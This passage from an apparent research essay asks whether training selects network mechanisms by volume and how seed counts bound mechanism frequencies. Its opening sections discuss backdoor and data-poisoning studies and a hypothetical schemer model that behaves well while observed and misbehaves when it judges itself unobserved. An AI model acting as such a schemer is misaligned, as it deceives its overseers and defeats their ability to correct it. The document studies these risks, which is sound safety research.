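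Dubiński and colleagues studied triggers that nobody chose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing something poisonous. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of general questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. These triggers are more like ones that could arise by accident, but the training data contained both the bad behaviour and its cue, so training again rewarded the association.

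Installed triggers can still provide some evidence about which rule a network learns when several fit the training data equally well. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained a model to respond to one particular eight-token citation of a technical standard. The model was expected to learn a general rule, such as responding to any technical authority followed by a section number, because this would be more compact than memorising the exact sequence, but it learned something narrower. In this case, an intuitive estimate of description length did not predict the trigger that training produced.

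### A schemer without a branch

A schemer might be a single general mechanism that works out which action best serves its goal in the circumstances, rather than an aligned model with a branch attached, as we have pictured it so far. The same mechanism would make the model behave well in training, where doing so best serves its goal, and behave differently where it could act on that goal without consequences.

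Suppose a route planner's developers test it only on days when a certain bridge is open, and it always sends drivers over the bridge. On the first day that the bridge is closed, it sends them by ferry. The planner finds the fastest available route every day, and the closure changes which route that is. All the instructions that find the ferry route were already in use when the bridge was open, and the planner has no separate part that detects the closure and switches to the ferry.

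If a schemer is like the planner, the branch calculation doesn't apply to it. It has no separate weights that affect the output only on rare inputs, so d is zero and there is no prior penalty for a branch at any n. Training on ordinary inputs has shaped the mechanism that produces its response to rare inputs, so that response is coherent without having to be picked out of a free volume. The schemer also has no code-length penalty for a branch, because its program contains no extra trigger or reply.

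In some experiments, models behave coherently in ways that their training data never showed for that context. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to act like the Terminator of the film sequels, who is good. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the original film came out with a bad Terminator, it behaved malevolently, although they had trained it only on good behaviour. The model's knowledge of the films seems to have supplied both the trigger and the response. This is closer to one mechanism giving different outputs in different circumstances than to a branch that training built piece by piece. But the model was imitating a character who is known to change sides, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would behave well in training as a means to its own goal.

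A defender of the branch calculation can reply that even a general schemer has to judge whether it is safe to misbehave, and that training corrects errors in this judgement in only one direction. If a change to the weights makes the model conclude during training that it is unobserved, it misbehaves and the loss rises. But the loss doesn't rise if the model comes to conclude that it is always observed, because its behaviour in training stays the same. A schemer's ability to recognise real opportunities could therefore decay without affecting the loss, just as the response in an unused branch can.

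The strength of this reply depends on what else the model uses the ability for. If it needs the same reasoning to work out who it is talking to or what will happen to its code, ordinary tasks will keep that reasoning accurate. If only scheming requires the reasoning, it is effectively a branch, and the weights that make it work on rare inputs incur the penalty derived above. A real schemer could fall anywhere between these cases, with a few weights used only for scheming and most of its mechanism shared with ordinary behaviour. The branch calculation covers only the scheming-specific weights. It doesn't determine whether the shared part, which pursues a different goal from the start, takes up more or less volume than the corresponding part of an aligned model.

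## Whether gradient descent selects mechanisms by volume

The prior penalties on branches and the odds based on the learning coefficient both describe a Bayesian learner. They predict the result of ordinary training only if the probability that gradient descent ends up in a region of weight space is roughly proportional to that region's prior volume. This assumption is called the volume hypothesis, and its versions differ in how closely they tie training to volume.

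### Three volume hypotheses

The strong version, as Scherlis and Belrose state it, is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the probability of landing near a particular minimum would then be proportional to the posterior integrated over the region around it. Training would therefore reach regions with the same loss in proportion to their volumes, whatever the optimiser. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every step, does sample from the posterior in principle, but would take unrealistically long.

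Under the basin hypothesis, the probability that training ends in a given basin is proportional to the basin's prior volume, though training may sample unevenly within it. A basin is the whole region from which training leads to a particular set of low-loss weights. For training without noise, the hypothesis is true almost by definition, because the starting weights determine where each run ends. But the volume of a basin is different from the volume of the solutions at the bottom, as the area that drains into a lake is different from the area of the lake's surface. Local volume, measured around a trained network, corresponds to the volume of the solutions. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour, but they did not attempt it. This volume would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces the behaviour.

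The restricted hypothesis concerns two regions, A and B, that both have low training loss. Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting weights, and let $f_t(w)$ be the density of trained networks at the setting w after t steps, relative to the density of starting weights there. Then

$$\log\frac{P_t(A)}{P_t(B)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)}}_{\text{volume}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\bar f_t(A)}{\bar f_t(B)}}_{\text{density}},$$

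where $\bar f_t$ is the average of $f_t$ over a region. This equation holds for any training method. At the start $f_t$ equals 1 everywhere, so the density term is zero. The strong hypothesis implies that it is also zero late in training if A and B have the same loss. The restricted hypothesis only requires it to stay smaller than the volume term.

Suppose A has $10^{200}$ times the volume of B, but trained networks are $10^{50}$ times as dense in B. Training still favours A by $10^{150}$ to 1, so the ranking by volume is right, even though the odds implied by volume alone are far off. If A had only 100 times the volume, a density ratio of 1,000 in favour of B would reverse the ranking. The restricted hypothesis is therefore more plausible when the volumes differ enormously. Scherlis and Belrose endorse it, but their experiments measured only volumes, not the density term.

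### Uneven sampling within one basin

A simple case shows why the strong hypothesis is not exactly true. Suppose the loss is a bowl that curves more steeply in some directions than others, and each weight starts from a Gaussian with variance 1. After time t, gradient descent with very small steps has multiplied a weight's distance from the bottom by $e^{-ht}$, where h is the curvature in that direction. The variance across training runs is therefore $e^{-2ht}$, whereas the Bayesian posterior after n examples has variance 1/(1 + nh).

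At t = 10, the variance across runs is about 0.135 in a direction with curvature 0.1 and about 0.000000002 in a direction with curvature 1. A posterior with n = 64 matches the first figure, but its variance in the steeper direction is about 0.015, more than seven million times too large. Gradient descent shrinks the variance in steep directions exponentially fast, and no choice of n reproduces this.

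Adding equal noise in every direction would make the distribution of runs converge to the posterior. But the noise in SGD is stronger in steep directions, so Scherlis and Belrose expect some mismatch with the posterior to remain. According to *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017), how closely SGD with a constant step size matches the posterior depends on how it is tuned. The mismatch could exaggerate the effect of volume. In experiments in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (2018), SGD found minima with more volume around them than Langevin dynamics did.

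If every network in a basin used the same mechanism, uneven sampling within the basin would not affect which mechanism training finds. Comparing separate regions matters more, and most experiments have done this by looking at functions or test accuracy.

### Counting the functions that training finds

Hubinger's evidence that SGD resembles random sampling came from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They repeated the training a million times on the same 10,000 images, starting from different weights each time, and stopped each run once the network classified all of the images correctly. They then recorded the network's labels for 100 test images and treated each set of labels as a function. There are $2^{100}$ (about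 $10^{30}$) possible sets.

For comparison, they drew a million sets of labels from a Bayesian posterior, using the Gaussian process approximation. The two methods gave the common functions similar probabilities, typically within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Bayesian sample. The probabilities also matched well for other optimisers, for photographs of clothing and for film reviews. Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier reported close agreement for two variants of SGD on a Boolean function, but also possible signs of divergence.

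This agreement over a space of $10^{30}$ possibilities is impressive, but it may depend on fewer quantities than that number suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that a network's errors on different test images were nearly independent, so one can predict the probability of a whole set of labels fairly well from 100 numbers, each giving the chance of an error on one image. The two methods could agree largely because networks from both tend to misclassify the same images.

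The Bayesian sample also came from an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. A related approximation for gradient descent itself, the neural tangent kernel, matched SGD less closely, missing functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs.

### Drawing weights until they fit

One can avoid such approximations by drawing random weights until a setting classifies every training example correctly. This "guess-and-check" method samples the successful settings strictly by volume. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) found that on small training sets it reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

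In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of this agreement to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network gets every training example right, and SGD nearly stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small image classifiers on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its classifications.

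When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that guess-and-check had found, it also improved almost all of them. These networks already classified the training images perfectly, so SGD was moving from typical successful weights to rarer ones that generalised better. SGD still did better than guess-and-check when Peleg and Hein stopped it after one pass through the data and compared networks with similar losses, after adjusting for the scale of their weights. These controls matter because SGD can otherwise keep lowering the loss after the last error disappears, which could make the comparison unequal.

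They varied network size to separate the optimiser's influence from the architecture's. Widening the network improved SGD's results and left those of guess-and-check about the same, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers worsened the results of guess-and-check and either worsened SGD's or left them unchanged, which they attributed to the architecture. These results all come from tiny training sets, because guess-and-check soon requires too much computation as the set grows. A network that guessed labels at random would fit 32 images only once in about four billion attempts.

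Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the task of recovering a table of numbers with a simple underlying structure from a limited set of weighted sums of its entries. The model represents the table as a product of weight matrices, optionally with an operation such as tanh between them. They proved that as the matrices get wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than drawing one setting at random and ignoring the data, whereas earlier work had proved that gradient descent generalises well in such problems. In the simplest case, guess-and-check fails because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent Gaussian numbers, so the measured sums give no information about the rest. With no operation between the matrices, adding more layers improves guess-and-check until it is perfect.

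The size of the training set might explain some of the disagreement. Pakman and colleagues used their random-walk method to find the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images. These are their results for handwritten digits with their smallest network, whose weights are all 1 or −1.

| Training images | Random sampling | SGD | Gradient descent on all images at once |
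|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead fell from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. The lead usually shrank in their other networks too, though for a deeper one it rose slightly between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that volume matters more as the data increase. But accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%. In this table, random sampling makes about 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600, so by that measure full gradient descent's advantage grew.

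Theory also supports the idea that randomly sampled networks can generalise well. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large ReLU network of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the large network's error rate falls roughly as wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof shows that the large network can contain the small one in so many ways that these settings take up far more volume than settings that generalise badly. It doesn't show that a typical sampled network works like the small one. When some labels are wrong, the proof adds a component that memorises them, which Madhow and Wang do not expect a sampled network to contain.

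### Equal function frequencies with different mechanisms

Even if training found each function exactly as often as random sampling of weights does, it could still find each mechanism at a different rate. Suppose two mechanisms, A and B, compute the function f, which makes up 10% of both the random draws and the training runs. Among random weights that compute f, 99% use A and 1% use B. Among trained networks that compute f, 1% use A and 99% use B. An experiment that counts only functions would show perfect agreement on f, although the odds of A over B would differ by a factor of 9,801 between the random draws and the trained networks.

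In Scherlis and Belrose's equation, the density ratio between two functions compares two averages, each taken over all the mechanisms for one function. Large departures from selection by volume can therefore cancel out within an average. Test accuracy is even less informative, since networks that make different mistakes can have the same accuracy. So the experiments with SGD, guess-and-check and Gaussian processes give no direct evidence that training selects mechanisms by volume.

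A difference in accuracy between SGD and random sampling is more informative, because the two must then be producing different functions, and so different proportions of mechanisms. Peleg and Hein's results therefore count against the strong hypothesis for mechanisms as well as functions, at least on small training sets.

Fan and colleagues came closer to comparing regions. On image tasks, networks trained on a given dataset had larger neighbourhoods than networks that also fitted it but were trained on more data, as one would expect if volume guides training. But on modular arithmetic and on separating points along a spiral, training sometimes found smaller neighbourhoods than the alternatives. The volume hypothesis could still hold if many small regions had more total volume than a few large ones, but the local volume around one network would then be a poor predictor of what training finds.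 Smaller batches also led to larger neighbourhoods, although the Bayesian posterior does not depend on batch size.

### Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory

Joar Skalse, one of the researchers who compared SGD with Bayesian sampling, agrees that networks tend to learn functions with low Kolmogorov complexity but denies that singular learning theory explains why. He argues that a learning machine can satisfy all the theory's assumptions and still generalise badly, so those assumptions cannot be the reason that neural networks generalise well. The learning coefficient depends on the architecture that represents a function, not only on the function.

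For example, suppose a model outputs $a\,g(x) + b^3h(x)$, where g is a simple function and h a complicated one. If the target is g, the best weights are a = 1 and b = 0. The loss grows as the square of the error in a and as the sixth power of b, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the target is h, λ = 1. If the output is instead $a^3g(x) + b\,h(x)$, the model can represent exactly the same functions, but λ is now 1 for g and 2/3 for h. The theory applies equally well to both models, so some further fact about real architectures is needed to explain why they resemble the first.

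Daniel Murfet, a leading proponent of applying the theory to neural networks, has accepted much of this dependence in his work on noisy Turing machines. That work includes a bound that links λ to program length. A similar bound for neural networks, if someone proved one, could supply the missing fact.

Skalse's criticism matters less when comparing two mechanisms inside one network, because both share the same architecture. But it is still uncertain whether gradient descent follows a ranking by λ. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, who include Murfet, concede that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. They defend the theory on the grounds that researchers have found it a useful guide when studying how structure develops in networks.

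### Mechanisms that training reaches first

A deeper objection is that gradient descent searches locally, whereas conditioning a prior on data considers every setting of the weights at once. Suppose a network has 50 inputs and must learn whether an odd number of those in a hidden subset are on. For a Bayesian learner that starts with all $2^{50}$ subsets equally probable, each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets, and after 60 examples the learner has almost certainly found the right one. But a guess that is wrong about a single input gives the right answer exactly half the time, as does a guess that is wrong about many. Getting closer to the right subset therefore doesn't improve accuracy until the guess is exactly right, so local search has almost nothing to follow.

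The same difference can affect which mechanism a network learns for one function. The table and the adder both return the last digit of a sum. Each answer stored in the table lowers the loss by itself, so training can build the table piece by piece. In the adder, a partial sum does little to lower the loss until later layers can combine it with the third number. Training might therefore reach the table first, and once every answer is right, the gradient is close to zero and further training changes the network little.

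If 99% of starting weights led to a table, training would usually produce tables even if adders took up a million times as much weight space. The volume term would favour adders by $10^6$, but the density term would favour tables by about $10^8$. Researchers call training path-dependent when its result depends on the route it takes, as it would here. Hubinger's simplicity argument assumes that training is not path-dependent.

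A network does not always keep the first solution it reaches. Grokking networks, for example, find another after they have fitted their training examples. Fan and colleagues suggest that their networks reached a region of large volume first because it was easier to find, then descended into a narrower one. The optimiser they used also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so the weights can keep moving even when the loss hardly changes.

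Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar sequence in Bayesian terms. A smaller λ can outweigh a slightly worse fit until there is enough data, as in the earlier example with a loss difference of 0.001 nats. If two solutions differ by Δλ in λ and by Δℓ in loss per example, the posterior switches to the more accurate one when n/log n reaches Δλ/Δℓ, ignoring constant factors. In that example, this happens at about n = 20,000. The posterior can therefore favour a simpler, less accurate and misaligned solution for a while, even if the training data specify the intended behaviour perfectly.

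To apply this to real training, they hypothesise that SGD after more steps behaves like a posterior with more examples. Their evidence is a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers learned to solve regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ (larger volume), then converged on a memorising solution with a higher one. Modular arithmetic networks memorise first and learn a general procedure later, but Fan and colleagues' measurements indicate that they also move from larger volume to smaller. Both cases fit the idea that training reaches high-volume solutions early, but those solutions may have come first because they were easier to build.

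The two explanations make different predictions when the mechanisms fit the data equally well. With no loss difference to offset λ, the Bayesian account predicts the mechanism with the smaller λ for large n, however training proceeds. Under path dependence, training can end with the other mechanism if it reaches that one first and stays there. Distinguishing the explanations would require repeating the same training many times and sorting the resulting networks by mechanism.

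## Mechanism frequencies across random seeds

The most direct way to find out which mechanisms training favours is to train many copies of a network that differ only in their random seed and count how many learn each mechanism. If k of N runs produce a given mechanism, k/N estimates its seed frequency. The counts depend on the rule for deciding when two networks share a mechanism.

Let $T(w_0, o)$ be the network that training produces from starting weights $w_0$ and data order $o$. The seed frequency of a mechanism m is

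$$q(m) = \Pr\left[\,T(w_0, o) \text{ uses } m\,\right],$$

with $w_0$ and $o$ drawn at random. Unlike the prior P(m), the seed frequency measures what the whole training process yields, including the effects of the optimiser, the data and the number of steps. The ratio of two seed frequencies is the left-hand side of Scherlis and Belrose's equation, so a count alone can't separate volume from density.

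### Runs that differ on unusual inputs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every run began with the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on HANS, which contains sentence pairs that share words but differ in structure. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will wrongly predict that it does. On pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

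The models were not exactly training-equivalent, since two of them agreed on only 93.1% of ordinary examples on average. But a model's accuracy on ordinary examples barely predicted how it would treat the unusual sentences. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that the models that did relatively well on such sentences and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss in weight space.

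All 100 runs started from the same pretrained model, so they did not capture the variation that comes from pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured that variation by repeating the pretraining as well as the fine-tuning. On the HANS pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, two models fine-tuned with different seeds agreed on 88.3% of answers if they shared a pretraining run and on 81.9% if they did not.

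Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied a cleaner case, in which two rules fit the training examples. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions, such as "my unicorn does move" into "does my unicorn move?" One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The two rules give the same answer on every question in the training data, but they differ on a statement such as "the dog that can bark is sleeping". The first rule gives "is the dog that can bark sleeping?" and the second gives "can the dog that bark is sleeping?"

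The researchers trained 80 seeds for each setting. On the sentences that separate the rules, a model scores 100% if it always follows the first rule and 0% if it always follows the second. With six layers, most seeds reached 100% and some scored 0%. With three layers, most seeds scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. The researchers also varied how many of the other training sentences favour the first rule rather than the second. Raising the share that favour the first made that rule more frequent but did not eliminate the second, even when all of those sentences favoured the first.

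This is close to the CoinRun problem, but with a probability for each outcome. Both rules fit the training questions, and the seed determined which one a network learned. The researchers sorted the networks by their answers, so strictly speaking they counted functions rather than mechanisms.

Some outcomes are rare enough that a few dozen runs would probably miss them. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment by Liška and colleagues, who trained 5,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Most failed on new combinations, but a small number generalised well.

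### Runs that differ only inside

He et al. give the clearest example of networks that behave the same but have different internals. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry the values of their hidden units forward. Each network had six hidden units and read six binary digits. After each digit, it had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. There are only 64 possible sequences, and all 30 networks reached 100% accuracy, so they gave the same answers on every input.

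After the third digit, the researchers replaced the values of some hidden units with those from a donor sequence and checked whether the final answer followed the donor. A network's circuit size is the smallest number of units for which the answer follows the donor more than 90% of the time. The researchers checked all 512 combinations of starting digits, donor digits and remaining digits, so the success rates have no sampling error.

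Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The function is the same in all three groups, so no measure defined on functions could have predicted this split.

It is less clear that the groups are three different mechanisms. Circuit size depends on applying a threshold to a continuous success rate, so a network whose best pair of units works 91% of the time has a circuit size of two, while one whose best pair works 89% of the time has a circuit size of at least three. Circuit size can also change during training while accuracy stays the same. In one recurrent network, it fell from four to three between two checkpoints that both had 100% accuracy. In a language model, with the threshold at 95%, it went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A count of circuit sizes therefore depends on the threshold and on when training stops.

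He and colleagues found the same dependence in five copies of GPT-2 small that differ only in their random seed. The task was again to name the recipient in a sentence, and they swapped attention heads. At a threshold of 90%, every copy needs exactly two heads. At 95%, three of the copies need two heads and the other two copies need three.

| Seed | Task accuracy | Success rate of best pair | Heads needed at 95% | Swaps to confirm that two heads suffice at 90% (median) |
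|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 528 |
| 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 3 | 43,756 |
| 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 391 |
| 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 3 | 72,728 |
| 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 656 |

The copies may be more alike than they appear in the fourth column. In four of them, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. In the fifth, seed 777, the heads are in layers 8 and 9. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter if the copies use different heads in the same layer.

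OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needs three heads at 90%, but it does not belong in the count because it is not another seed of the same training recipe.

### What finite experiments can certify

The last column of the table varies so much because of a general limit that He and colleagues proved. Take a claim about a network's mechanism, such as "some pair of heads succeeds more than 90% of the time". Let D be the average information that one trial gives to distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false, measured as a KL divergence in nats. Any method that is sure to confirm the claim eventually, and accepts false claims with probability at most α, needs on average at least

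$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

trials. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when one tries to distinguish function-equivalent networks by their outputs alone.

If the true success rate is 90% plus a small gap Δ, D is about $\Delta^2/0.18$, so halving the gap quadruples the number of swaps needed to confirm the claim. For seed 343 the gap is about half a percentage point, so the minimum is roughly 21,000 swaps at α = 5%. The method that He and colleagues used typically took 72,728.

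Confirming that no pair of heads is enough also takes more work than confirming that some pair is, because it requires ruling out every pair instead of finding one that works. Ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000 swaps in the larger language models examined.

Researchers usually just estimate the success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and check whether it passes the threshold. He et al. tested this method on false claims, where the true rate missed the threshold by half a percentage point. It accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. A study that sorted networks from hundreds of seeds this way could put many of them in the wrong group.

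### Clock and pizza

Researchers disagree about whether networks learn two distinct mechanisms for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition that wraps round at 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles, as on a clock face, and the researchers identified two ways of using a circle to add.

The "clock" mechanism adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. The "pizza" mechanism takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle, and works out which slice it falls in. For inputs a and b, the scores they give to a possible answer c are

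$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),$$

where w is a multiple of 2π/59 that sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Usually, both scores are highest at the right answer. But if a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero, so the network can barely tell the slices apart. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One pizza network answered 32.8% of questions correctly when the researchers left it a single circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

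Zhong and colleagues sorted networks automatically, mainly by how much the score of the right answer depended on a − b. Networks that relied more on attention tended to use the clock, and wider networks needed more attention to do so. But the researchers chose the attention setting at random for each run, and in some experiments the width too, so the shares of clocks and pizzas come from a mixture of architectures and don't show how often each mechanism appears across seeds for any one architecture. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy had circular arrangements.

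Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the clock and the pizza are separate mechanisms in practice. They trained hundreds of networks from different seeds, including the designs that supposedly produce clocks and those that produce pizzas. They then analysed all the neurons tuned to one circle as a group. In their model, the input to a neuron before its non-linear operation is

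$$\cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R),$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the angles of the two numbers, and the neuron learns the shifts $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$. If the two shifts are always equal, the group as a whole represents the sum of two points on a circle, which is the first step of the pizza mechanism. If they are independent, it represents both numbers separately, and the possible values form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

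Both attention designs mostly learned nearly equal shifts, so both produced the pizza's representation. The researchers found the same in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The torus appeared in a different design that receives the two numbers side by side. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat it as part of the same family because a linear map turns the torus into the pizza's disc. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion at a more abstract level. It acknowledges low-level differences between clocks and pizzas but interprets both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others.

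Counting seeds can't resolve this disagreement because the categories have to be chosen before the counting starts. The later work does show that grouping networks by their outputs can suggest a larger internal difference than examining their neurons directly would support.

Even a real difference between seeds may be temporary. Schiffman's modular-addition networks started with different sets of rotations, but each ended up using almost all of the available ones. Schiffman attributes this to the penalty on large weights, because spreading the computation over every rotation needs the smallest total weight. When Schiffman turned the penalty off after the networks had generalised, they kept their sparser sets.

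### Language models trained from many seeds

Language models are usually trained with only a few seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest public collection, has 50 runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was cut into sequences, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Zhao and colleagues cite fine-tuning experiments by Dodge and colleagues in which starting weights and data order contributed about equally to the variation in performance.

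Training was mostly stable. Models of the same size had similar accuracy across seeds, except for two of the 410-million-weight models, whose loss had spiked during training. But models with similar accuracy still differed in many of their answers. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds at the end of training was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Models trained with different seeds seem to differ most where the data provide the least evidence. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the word probabilities of models that differ only in their seed. Predictions converged faster and more reliably for frequent tokens than for rare ones. In larger models, the predictions came closer together again late in training, but in smaller models they never did. The weaker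 convergence on rare tokens fits the earlier calculation for rare-input branches.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how internal structure developed in four models trained from different seeds and finds the same large-scale pattern in all of them.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the PolyPythias models to connect a difference in behaviour to a specific mechanism. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds did, but at different points in training. In each case the ability appeared suddenly, when some attention heads learned to attend to the previous token and others learned to copy. Transplanting the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the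 ability appeared recovered most of it.

Here, too, a mechanism's frequency across seeds depends on when in training one counts. Halfway through, it might be present in only four of ten runs because the other six haven't learned it yet.

Zhao and colleagues obtained larger samples by taking a pretrained Qwen2.5 model, resetting its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and training it further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data were multiple-choice questions, the models with 500 million weights split into two clusters. Models in one cluster almost never produced a valid answer, while those in the other scored at least as well as guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models were in or near the better cluster. The models with 1.5 billion weights were all in or near the better cluster at 10%.

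The average loss on ordinary text showed no such split. Its distribution across seeds was smooth with a single peak, so nobody could have identified the clusters from the usual training curves. Seed frequencies also transferred poorly in this experiment. After a modest change in the data or the size of the model, seeds that had split evenly between the clusters nearly all fell into one.

### How many runs it takes

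Suppose a mechanism has seed frequency q and does not appear in any of N independent runs. The probability of this is $(1-q)^N$. Setting it equal to 5% gives the largest frequency that the runs leave plausible, the upper 95% bound:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation holds for large N because ln 20 is about 3.

| Runs without the mechanism | Upper 95% bound on its seed frequency |
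|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a mechanism doesn't appear in 30 runs, we can rule out only frequencies above about one in ten. A mechanism that arises in 5% of runs would be absent from all 30 runs 21% of the time. Ruling out a frequency of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs. Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks to recognise digits, which would lower the bound to 3 in a million, but they recorded only the networks' outputs.

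Mechanisms that do appear also have uncertain frequencies. For the recurrent networks of He and colleagues, the exact 95% intervals are as follows.

| Circuit size | Runs out of 30 | Estimated frequency | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 units | 10 | 33% | 17% to 53% |
| 3 units | 19 | 63% | 44% to 80% |
| 4 units | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 17% |

Even the ranking of the two common sizes is uncertain. If they were equally frequent, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 19 would occur about 14% of the time. At the higher threshold, two of the five GPT-2 copies need three heads, which is compatible with any frequency from 5% to 85%.

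Identifying rare mechanisms also requires extremely accurate sorting. Suppose 1 network in 10,000 uses a mechanism, and the sorting method wrongly detects it in 1% of the others. Among 30,000 networks, about 3 would have the mechanism, and the method would wrongly detect it in about 300 others. Researchers would have to examine all 303 again with a better method, such as the longer experiments of He and colleagues.

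These limits also make seed counts a weak way to confirm the very large odds that the earlier sections predict from volume. Whether a Bayesian learner disfavoured a mechanism by a factor of $10^{8}$ or $10^{150}$, researchers who trained a million networks would almost certainly never see it, so its absence could not distinguish the two predictions. But seeing it even a few times would be strong evidence that training does not follow those odds.

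### Models trained once

Developers usually train a large language model from scratch only once, because of the cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a set of ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion weights each, trained by Madaan and colleagues. If none of the ten had a mechanism, the upper bound on its frequency would still be 26%, and with a single run the bound is 95%. Finding that one model lacks a mechanism is therefore almost no evidence about how often the same training would produce it.

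Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times takes much less compute than pretraining many models, but every run then shares whatever mechanisms that model already had, so a hundred fine-tuned copies sample the fine-tuning process a hundred times but pretraining only once. In the experiments in *The MultiBERTs*, varying the pretraining run produced disagreement between models that varying only the fine-tuning run did not.

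Developers also can't train thousands of small models and assume that the mechanism frequencies will hold for a large one. Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues show that these frequencies can change sharply with model size and data. Small models could still reveal a trend, for example if a mechanism became steadily rarer over several sizes, but applying that trend to a model thousands of times larger would be an extrapolation.

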